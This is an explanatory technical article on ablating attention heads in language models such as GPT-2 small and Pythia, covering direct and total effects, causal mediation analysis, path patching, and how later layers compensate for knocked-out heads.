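# Direct and Total Effects of Ablating Attention Heads, and Why Redundancy Hides Knockouts More Than Grafts

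## Attention heads, the residual stream, and replacing a head's output

Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. They replace one part's output, usually with a value that carries little or no information about the input, and measure how much the network's answer changes. In language models, the part is often an attention head, one of many small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers commonly treat the size of the change as the head's importance, but later parts of the model often make up for some of what the head supplied, so a head that contributes a great deal can look unimportant. The opposite experiment copies a head's output into a run that lacks the right answer. Redundancy affects this experiment less in some cases, but not all. The results of both experiments depend on how a language model adds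 together the outputs of its parts to produce an answer.

### From tokens to scores

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers. Much of the work on ablated heads uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then applies two blocks to these vectors. The first is a set of attention heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position without using the other positions.

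Only the heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head multiplies the vector there by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors at $i$ and at every earlier position by another matrix to get "keys". The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling and a softmax (a function that makes numbers positive and makes them sum to one), give the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head's output is a weighted sum:

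$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two more of the head's matrices. The attention weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and $W_O W_V$ determines what information it passes on.

Each block adds its output to the vector already at that position and overwrites nothing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Software usually computes all the heads of a layer together and multiplies their stacked results by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as letting each head add its own vector separately. After the last layer, the stream at the final token is therefore

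$$r = e + \sum_{h} c_h + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $c_h$ the output of head $h$, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ (leaving out constant bias terms). For GPT-2 small the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Whatever a head adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it. Heads in the same layer all receive the same input, so a change in one of them cannot alter its neighbours. Only blocks further along can respond.

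To get a prediction out of $r$, the model first normalises it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard operation, LayerNorm, as

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

with $\mu(r)$ and $\sigma(r)$ the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $r$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ vectors that training has fixed. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the normalised stream is the logit of $w$, its raw score, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

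Everything after the sum is linear except the division by $\sigma(r)$, which depends on all the terms at once. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which treats the normalisation as a fixed linear map on a given input, so that each logit splits into one contribution per component plus a constant. This split is exact for an unmodified run but becomes an approximation when a head's output is changed, because the new value of $\sigma(r)$ rescales every other contribution too.

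### The indirect object task

Research on heads that stand in for one another began largely with a single sentence pattern. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong answer is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. They generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names.

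One number can then describe the model's performance on a prompt. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

The mean logit difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 means the right name gets about 35 times ($e^{3.56}$) the probability of the wrong one.

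The logit difference inherits the additive form of the stream. Let $d$ be $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, with the fixed factors $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean folded in, and let $c_k$ stand for any of the 157 terms. Then

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)} \sum_k \langle c_k, d \rangle + \text{constant}$$

A head writes toward "Mary" if the product $\langle c_k, d \rangle$ is positive and toward "John" if it is negative. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by contrasts in the same kind of projection, without the final normalisation.

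The output can also be scored in other ways, such as by the probability of "Mary", and the choice matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose between these two, so it affects the probability of "Mary" but not the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also caution that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately as well.

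Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. In outline, these heads pick out the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Heads in early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 move that information to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". At the last token, the Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), attend to "Mary" and add a vector that raises its logit. Their attention weight on the indirect object averages 0.59.

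Name Movers generally copy the name they attend to, whether or not it is the sentence's answer. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending entirely to some name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower those names' logits, so Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Movers.

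### Clean and corrupted prompts

A head's output on the Mary prompt may reflect several things, such as the sentence's grammar, the fact that a name should come next, and which name it should be. To isolate the last of these, researchers compare two runs. The clean run uses a prompt that calls for the answer under study. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt in which the information that determines the answer is missing or different.

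One way to corrupt the Mary prompt is to swap the roles of the two names by changing one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The first two names stay in place, but the correct ending is now "John". Because this is also an ordinary prompt of the task, the logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", should average about −3.56. Another way is to use three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and still calls for a name, but no single name is correct. "Mary" and "John" do not appear, so with names drawn at random their logit difference should average zero. The gap between clean and corrupted runs is then about 7.1 for the name swap and about 3.6 for the unrelated names, so the same change in logit difference is about half as large a share of the gap under the name swap.

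The two corruptions also expose different components, because swapping activations between two prompts can only detect what differs between them. The name swap leaves both names in place, so a head that only stores "Mary" at that name's position does much the same in both runs and will not show up. It will show up when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. A head that signals only that a name comes next will not show up with either corruption, because a name comes next in all three prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finished account of it.

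Some earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that this disrupts the model's mechanism as well as the information in the prompt. On clean prompts, Name Mover attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. Swapping the names kept the same pattern with the roles exchanged, whereas adding noise split the attention into 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. This is their main reason for preferring corrupted prompts that resemble the model's ordinary inputs.

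### What to put in the head's place

A knockout runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one head's output, $c_h$, with some other vector. The replacement has to happen before the layer's heads are added together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural but incorrect implementation that zeroes a block of numbers in the attention layer's combined output. By then the output matrix has mixed all the heads, so zeroing the block doesn't isolate any of them.

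Even with the right target there remains the choice of value. It helps to split a head's output into its average over some reference set of prompts and the part that varies with the prompt, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$c_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Replacing the output with **zero** removes both parts. This is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Wang and colleagues argue that later layers may depend on $\mu_h$ as a constant offset, and they found zeroing noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments and repeats them with means as a check. It acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

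**The mean** keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(x)$, so the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. An average over the task's own prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Mean replacement can be less informative outside such controlled prompts. *Thinking Sparks!*, which studies models trained for reasoning, found that it often failed to distinguish groups of heads, and the paper's main results use zeroing.

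A mean can also be a vector that the head never produces. For example, a Name Mover's mean output slightly promotes a hundred first names at once. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations it could really have.

**An activation from another prompt** avoids that problem, since the head did produce it. Conmy and colleagues also prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it, although on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their search method did poorly with activations from other prompts and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. The vector is normal on its own, but it may conflict with the rest of the stream, which still comes from the clean prompt. It also adds information from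 the other prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of the original information "deletion" and the arrival of misleading information "spoofing". A knockout measures their combined effect.

The indirect object task shows how much this can matter. Suppose a Name Mover contributes +1.5 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, and ignore any changes that replacing its output causes in the rest of the model.

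| Replacement value | What it removes | What it puts in | Head's contribution afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and variation | Nothing | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | Variation only | A weak push toward names in general | About 0 | About −1.5 |
| Activation from one prompt with unrelated names | The push toward "Mary" | A push toward "Alice" or "Bob" | About 0 | About −1.5 |
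| Activation from the name-swapped prompt | The push toward "Mary" | A push toward "John" | About −1.5 | About −3.0 |

The last knockout, the name swap, causes twice as large a drop as the others. Half of that drop comes from spoofing, where the replacement output pushes the model toward the wrong name. A large drop after a name swap therefore doesn't show that the head contributed that much to the answer.

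The replacement values also differ in how they affect the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and looked at the tokens where the head had contributed most to the right answer. The divisor $\sigma(r)$ shrank on all of these tokens when the replacement was zero, on 98.75% when it was the mean, and on 90.66% when it was an activation from unrelated text. A smaller divisor enlarges every remaining contribution, so part of the measured effect comes from the normalisation.

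Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant vector that damages the model's predictions least. For the median component on the indirect object task, it did 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using an activation from a random prompt of the task.

None of these choices explains the result that started the research on compensation. The Name Movers write strongly toward "Mary", so going by the sum alone, the model should lose most of what they write when they are removed. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the same three heads changed the logit difference by just 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57.

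## Direct, indirect and total effects of a head

The result for the Name Movers compares what the heads add to the final sum with how far the answer moves when researchers replace the heads' output and let the rest of the model run. For a single head, the first quantity is its direct effect and the second is its total effect. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable.

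### Effects through an intermediate variable

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Let $Y(t, a)$ be a patient's recovery with treatment $t$ (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and aspirin intake $a$, and let $A(t)$ be the amount of aspirin the patient takes under treatment $t$. There are then three effects:

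$$\text{total} = Y(1, A(1)) - Y(0, A(0))$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(1, A(0)) - Y(0, A(0))$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(0, A(1)) - Y(0, A(0))$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the aspirin level is one this patient would actually reach. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes the aspirin at a level the investigator chooses.

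In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, then the direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both zero. The total effect is 1, because the patient recovers when given the drug and takes aspirin with it.

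Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. For this patient, that indirect effect comes from taking away the aspirin while keeping the drug. This loses the whole recovery, an effect of −1. The direct effect is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because the investigator would have to observe the same patient with and without the treatment. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that language models don't have this problem, since researchers can run the same prompt under any intervention.

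Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In one prompt, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they changed "she" to "he" and measured how this edit changed the relative probability of two continuations, "was screaming" and "was caring". The edit corresponds to the drug, and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. To measure the indirect effect through a head, they kept the original prompt, gave the head the attention weights it has on the edited prompt, and let the rest of the model respond.

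Later work on self-repair treats the change in the head itself as the cause, so in its terms the result of this experiment is the head's *total* effect. Vig and colleagues also use "direct effect" differently, for the influence of the prompt edit while the head stays fixed, which does not measure what the head writes.

### Splitting a knockout into two parts

Take the change in the head as the cause. Let $z$ be the head's output on the clean prompt and $z'$ its replacement. Let $M$ stand for all the later components that can respond, with $M(z)$ their outputs when the head outputs $z$, and $M(z')$ their outputs on the same prompt when the head outputs $z'$. Finally, let $Y(z, m)$ be the score of the model's answer, such as the logit difference, when the head outputs $z$ and the later components output $m$. The three effects are then

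$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$
$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z))$$
$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(z, M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$

Adding and subtracting $Y(z', M(z))$ splits the total effect into two brackets:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{[\,Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z))\,]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{[\,Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z', M(z))\,]}_{\text{downstream response}}$$

The direct effect is the change from replacing the head's own contribution while every later component is held at its clean output. The downstream response is the further change when later components are free to react to the replacement. It is called self-repair when it has the opposite sign to the direct effect. For example, if removing a Name Mover directly lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and later heads then write an extra 1.2 toward "Mary", the total effect is −0.3.

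The split is Pearl's relation applied to a head. The downstream response is the indirect effect of changing $z'$ back to $z$, with its sign reversed. It need not equal IE as defined above, which measures the later components' reaction with the head's own contribution still in the sum. The two differ by

$$Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z')) + Y(z, M(z))$$

This is an interaction term. It is zero if the score is the sum of one part that depends only on the head and another that depends only on the later components. It is nonzero for the patient who needs both the drug and aspirin.

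In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) brought these definitions to the study of self-repair, ablating whole attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their formulas for the total and direct effects match the ones above. Their printed formula for the indirect effect differs because it sets the later components to $m(x')$, their outputs on the other prompt $x'$, instead of $M(z')$, their outputs on the original prompt after the head's replacement.

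Suppose a researcher replaces a Name Mover's output with its activation from the name-swapped prompt. Under the standard definition, the later components still run on the original prompt and react only to the change in this one head. If some of them compensate for the change, they write more toward "Mary" and the indirect effect is positive. Under the printed formula, the later components take their outputs from the swapped prompt, where the right answer is "John". Their combined push toward "John" would make the indirect effect negative, and much of that effect would be unrelated to the head. Even a head that no later component depends on could get a large indirect effect.

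The formula also fits poorly with the surrounding text, where McGrath and colleagues describe the indirect effect as a unit's influence through downstream units. The discrepancy does not affect their measurements of compensation, which do not use the formula.

### Why direct effects add up in the logits

The logit difference is a sum of contributions divided by the normalisation scale $\sigma(r)$, plus a constant. Suppose a researcher changes the head's output from $c_h$ to $c_h'$ and holds everything else fixed, including $\sigma(r)$. All the other terms cancel when the old score is subtracted from the new one, which leaves

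$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{\langle c_h' - c_h,\, d\rangle}{\sigma(r)}$$

If the researcher changes several outputs at once and still holds the scale $\sigma(r)$ fixed, the same cancellation gives one such term for each changed component, so their joint effect is exactly the sum of their separate direct effects. If $\sigma(r)$ were free to change, the sum would only approximate the joint effect.

Now let the later components respond. Write $c_k'$ for the output of a later component $k$ after the head's replacement. The total effect becomes

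$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE}_h + \sum_{k \in M} \frac{\langle c_k' - c_k,\, d\rangle}{\sigma(r)} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the change in the scale itself contributes. Apart from $\varepsilon$, the downstream response is a sum of changes in the later components' own direct contributions. Researchers can therefore find out which components compensate by comparing each one's contribution before and after the knockout. With the scale frozen, the score also separates into a part for the head and a part for the later components. The interaction term vanishes, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect after all.

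McGrath and colleagues call the summed changes in later attention and MLP layers the compensatory effect. Rushing and Nanda count the whole difference between the total and direct effects, including $\varepsilon$, as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues score the token with the highest predicted probability, and Rushing and Nanda score the correct next token. Neither paper uses a logit difference between two chosen answers. Both subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That average is linear in the stream once the scale is fixed, so the contributions still add up.

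Total effects do not add up in this way, because two components may act on the same later one. When Vig and colleagues changed all the neurons of GPT-2 small together, their bias measure rose by 112.3 times its starting value, while the effects of changing the neurons separately summed to 4.0. Part of that gap may come from the measure, a ratio of probabilities, in which small changes multiply. For attention heads, which were tested on different prompts, the joint effect and the sum of separate effects differed by at most 11.3% across the GPT-2 models.

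### Measuring the effects

**Direct logit attribution** needs only the clean run. It calculates the head's contribution to the logit difference as $\langle c_h, d\rangle / \sigma(r)$, the dot product of the head's output at the last token with $d$, divided by the clean run's $\sigma(r)$. Many papers call this the head's direct effect, although strictly it is the direct effect of adding the head's output to a sum that lacks it. Replacing the output with zero has the same effect with the sign reversed.

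Other replacements also contribute to the output, as the name swap does by pushing it toward "John", and the calculation has to include these contributions. McGrath and colleagues consider the replacement's contribution negligible when the source prompts are well chosen. They drew replacements from 15 other prompts, which on average brought the ablated layer's contribution close to zero, but results varied considerably between replacements.

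Only components that write at the last token can have a nonzero attribution, because the model computes its prediction from that position. A head that writes at an earlier position can influence the prediction only if a later attention head moves that information to the last token.

**Path patching** measures the effect of a change along chosen paths through the model. Pearl had earlier generalised direct and indirect effects to "path-specific" effects, where a change travels along some paths while all others carry their original values. Wang and colleagues introduced a version of this for language models, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour comes from.

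Wang and colleagues run the model four times. The first two runs are on the clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and they save the activations from both. In the third run, on the clean prompt, they replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted run, freeze all the other heads at their clean outputs, and record what reaches a chosen receiver, such as the end of the residual stream or the query input of a later head. In the fourth run, also on the clean prompt, they set the receiver to the recorded value and compute everything after it normally.

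When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the last run only has to compute the logits, so the result is a kind of direct effect. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers this way. They tested every head at the last token and averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the final layers changed the logit difference much. Patching the three Name Movers lowered it, and patching the Negative Name Movers raised it. If the receiver is instead a later head's queries, the same procedure measures one indirect route.

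An ordinary knockout measures the total effect. The researcher replaces the head's output in the clean run, recomputes everything after it, and subtracts the original score from the new one. Which components the knockout can affect depends on the architecture. In GPT-2, it can affect the MLP in the head's own layer, because that MLP runs after the attention heads. The Pythia models run the two in parallel, so the knockout can affect only later layers.

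The procedures differ in what they hold at its clean value:

| Procedure | Later attention heads | Later MLPs | Final normalisation scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution, as in McGrath and colleagues | Held | Held | Held | Direct effect |
| Path patching to the output, as in Wang and colleagues | Held | Recomputed | Recomputed | Direct effect, including routes through MLPs |
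| Ordinary knockout | Recomputed | Recomputed | Recomputed | Total effect |

Papers treat MLPs differently, which easily confuses readers who compare them. Wang and colleagues call a path direct if it passes through no other attention head, so they count a head's influence on the answer through a later MLP as part of the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues count the same influence as part of the downstream response.

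Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a later MLP responds by writing −0.4. Replacing the head's output with zero also removes the MLP's −0.4, so the total effect is −0.6, ignoring changes in scale. If MLPs are held fixed, the direct effect is −1.0 and self-repair is 0.4. If routes through MLPs count as direct, the direct effect is −0.6 and there is no self-repair. Both descriptions are correct, but their amounts of self-repair are not comparable.

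The relation between the two can be written out by separating the later attention heads $A$ from the later MLPs $F$. Let $F(z, a)$ be the MLPs' outputs when the head outputs $z$ and the later attention heads output $a$. Write $a = A(z)$ for the later heads' clean outputs, and hold the scale fixed. Wang and colleagues' direct effect is then

$$[\,Y(z', a, F(z, a)) - Y(z, a, F(z, a))\,] + [\,Y(z', a, F(z', a)) - Y(z', a, F(z, a))\,]$$

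The left bracket is the direct effect with everything else held fixed, and the right bracket is the MLPs' reaction with only the later heads held fixed. Self-repair figures from different papers are comparable only if they all include this reaction or all exclude it.

### What the self-repair number means

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

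$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

They give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They replace its output with one from unrelated text, which on average contributes almost nothing to that logit, so its direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the direct loss.

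The 0.3 is a net figure. It could come from one later head contributing 0.3 more than before, or from several contributing 0.8 more while others contribute 0.5 less. Likewise, a figure of zero could mean that no later component's contribution changed or that the changes cancelled out.

The sign also needs care. In the table below, the top row is Rushing and Nanda's example and the other rows use invented numbers.

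| Head's contribution before the knockout | Direct effect of the knockout | Change in the logit | Self-repair by the formula | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Later components offset part of the loss |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | They more than offset it |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | They do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | They offset part of a gain |
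| 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | The head acts only through later components |

Two rows have the same figure, −0.3, for opposite reasons, so readers need the head's direct effect to interpret the formula's result. If the head had been raising the correct token's logit, the negative figure means that the knockout also harmed later components. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" and do not count it as self-repair. If the head had been lowering the correct token's logit, removing it should raise the logit, and a negative figure means that later components cancelled some of the rise.

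The indirect object task provides a real example of the last row. The heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", several tokens before the end of the prompt. They cannot write into the final sum, so their direct effect on the answer is exactly zero. Their output reaches the answer through the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads. These act mainly on the Name Movers' queries.

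Both groups show that heads with little or no direct effect can control the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads with activations from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. In a related test, they changed only the information about where the repeated name first occurs. Changing it in the earlier heads that detect repetition lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-Inhibition Heads. These experiments patched several heads at once with misleading information, so the effects are larger than knocking out a single head would produce.

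Ranking heads by direct effect would put the Name Movers near the top but miss the heads that determine which name they copy. Ranking by total effect would find many of those heads, but it could place a Name Mover low if later heads compensate for its ablation. McGrath and colleagues found the same contrast between whole layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while ablating the last layers had little effect beyond the direct one.

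When a head affects the logit both directly and through later heads, the self-repair formula cannot separate compensation from damage. Suppose a head writes 0.5 toward the answer and also supplies information that lets a later head write another 1.0. A knockout removes both contributions, and a third head then makes up for 0.8. The logit falls by 0.7, and the formula gives −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2, which looks like slight damage even though the third head made up for more than half of the total loss. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers only the repair of direct effects. Their measure is easiest to interpret for heads near the end of the model, where few later components could depend on the head's output.

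## How much of a knockout later layers make up for

### The Name Mover knockout

Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers together, using mean replacement, to check that they had not missed any similar heads. They were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching they had used to find the three Name Movers, this time with those heads knocked out. Heads that had pushed slightly toward the right name before the knockout were now the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers pushed against the right name less, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed toward it. Wang and colleagues kept eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Movers.

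Four of these eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to names and copy them much as the Name Movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, which is the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the repeated name.

"Backup" is a loose label for at least two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. The knockout could not have changed their outputs, because they are in the same layer as two of the heads that Wang and colleagues removed and one layer before the third. Their measured effect could have risen only through something later in the model, such as an MLP or the final normalisation, or it may have been above 2% all along.

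The 5% is a share of the model's whole score. The share of the loss that later components made up for also depends on how much the three heads wrote toward "Mary". A drop of 0.18 means that later components made up for 94% of the loss if the heads wrote 3.0 in total, or 82% if they wrote 1.0.

In *MURANO*, a paper that introduces software for this kind of experiment, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout with mean replacement. The logit difference rose about 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520. When they patched heads one at a time and held the others fixed, the same three heads lowered the score more than any others in the model. They conclude only that the knockout does not show the heads to be necessary. The two results differ in direction, but in both the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right name.

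Both come from one small model and one sentence pattern. Wang and colleagues themselves asked whether the effect would appear elsewhere.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found this compensation by later layers in a much larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time.

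McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution to the answer and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs, which normally push down the model's leading answer, pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the output still gets worse on average.

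Across all prompts, they compared the summed changes in later layers' contributions with the direct effect of the layer they removed. At middle layers, the later changes restored about 70% of the loss. A line fitted to the two quantities at each layer had a slope below one for all layers past layer 13, so on average the repair there was incomplete.

At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how much of the loss was repaired. If later layers always made up for exactly 10% of a loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

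The 70% also isn't an estimate for a typical head, because McGrath and colleagues removed all of the many heads in an attention layer at once, and some of those heads may make the answer less likely.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, and that removing a single head might give cleaner results. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They tested the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of general text that the Pythia models were trained on. They used fewer tokens for other models, including Llama-7B.

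Rushing and Nanda first averaged over all tokens in Pythia-1B. For many heads, removing the head lowered the logit of the correct next token by less than the head had been contributing. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can make up for the loss. Most heads contribute a lot on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda then looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, every model family made up for the removal of many of its later-layer heads. It usually did so only partially, and removing the head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

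How much later components make up for a lost head varies widely between tokens, which averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, later components offset part of the loss on average. On some tokens they offset far less, and on others they more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14, the direct effect was often large but hardly predicted how far the logit would move after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may make up for the loss of this head almost completely. They reject any simple rule, such as that the model always makes up for 70% of the loss of a late head.

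They also give no overall percentage, because a few tokens where the head contributes very little can dominate the average. If a head contributes 0.01 on some token and later components then add 0.05, the repair comes to 500%. Limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100% avoids this but makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could mean that later components make up for 30% of the loss on every token, or for all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

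Some kinds of head may get no repair. Rushing and Nanda note informally that they did not seem to find it for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time.

### Larger and newer models

Few measurements cover more recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The most detailed recent results are in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), but they come mainly from the older Pythia family. The researchers studied why compressing a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, harms some models more than others. To answer this, they had to separate the damage to a group of heads from the repair that followed.

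They returned to the indirect object task and zeroed the outputs of heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. The models have 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed enough heads to cause a direct loss of roughly 0.8 in the logit difference, then measured how much the logit difference changed on 2,000 new prompts. In the table below, the share made up is the direct loss minus the fall in the logit difference, divided by the direct loss. A negative fall means the logit difference rose.

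| Pythia model | Direct loss | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the knockout left the right name slightly further ahead than before. In the two largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. Most of the decline in how much later layers make up for comes between the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison includes only one trained model of each size, so some of this pattern could be peculiar to these six models.

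The share of the loss that later layers make up for also depends on the damage. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from each model, the direct losses ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7, and later components made up for about 80% of the loss in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. When the researchers instead kept the heads but rounded their weights to 4-bit numbers, later components made up for 45% in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. The same rounding test on OPT, another family of models, gave 59% at 125 million parameters and 2% at 6.7 billion.

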